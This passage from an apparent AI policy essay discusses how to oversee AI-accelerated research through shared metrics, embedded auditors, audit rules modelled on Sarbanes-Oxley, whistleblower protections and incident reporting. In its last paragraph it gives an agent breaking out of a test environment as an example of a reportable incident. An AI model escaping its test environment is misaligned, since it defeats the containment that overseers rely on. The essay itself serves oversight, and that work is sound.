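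The figures also have to mean the same thing at each company. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. The second statement is an if-then rule in outline, but it has no agreed test of "safe" and no one appointed to decide whether the test has been met.

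### Auditors, whistleblowers and incident reports

Embedded auditors could judge whether the condition has been met. Anthropic has given six outside researchers the same access to its systems as employees have, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). In November OpenAI announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for settling disputes, interviewing employees, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. These procedures matter because METR's experience at Anthropic shows that an evaluator can have excellent access and still be unable to publish most of its best evidence.

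The Korea Times opinion piece proposes rules modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. That law makes company managers assess their internal controls over financial reporting, and requires many public companies to have an independent auditor check those controls too. A similar rule could require an audit of the controls over automated research. The analogy works well for independence but less well for measurement, because accountants have detailed standards for what counts as revenue, while there is no agreed standard for how much AI speeds up research. An early audit could therefore check whether the company monitors its agents as it claims to, which is easier to verify than a speed-up.

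Audits also need people who understand the research and don't depend on the company. Anthropic plans to invest at least $1 billion over five years in a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to expand independent assessment, and Accenture will contribute another $1 billion. The money could relieve a shortage of assessors, but assessors who depend on a developer's funding may be slow to criticise that developer. Every additional person with access is also a security risk, which is presumably one reason OpenAI plans to have its assessors work in a secure environment on site.

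Whistleblowers can report what auditors don't see. SB 53 protects employees who reasonably believe that their company's activities create a catastrophic danger or break the law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill from May 2025, would strengthen such protections. But crossing a voluntary threshold breaks no law, and METR considered the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models low. An employee who knew that the private estimate was close to two might have had trouble qualifying for protection under SB 53. Congress could fix this by protecting employees who report that a company has misstated where it stands relative to its own published thresholds. Even then, many employees would hesitate to report something that could lower the value of their shares. Anthropic's staff hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, according to NPR.

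Incident reports are cheaper than regular measurements of what AI does in research, and they cover events that are easier to define, such as an agent breaking out of a test environment. They would help governments count small failures and compare companies. Their main drawback is that a company that looks harder for incidents will report more of them and may appear more dangerous than a careless rival, so regulators should also ask how much monitoring each company does. Incident reports also arrive only after something has gone wrong, and research can double in speed without a single incident. A rule that has to take effect before the harm therefore still needs regular measurements, even if incident reporting works perfectly.
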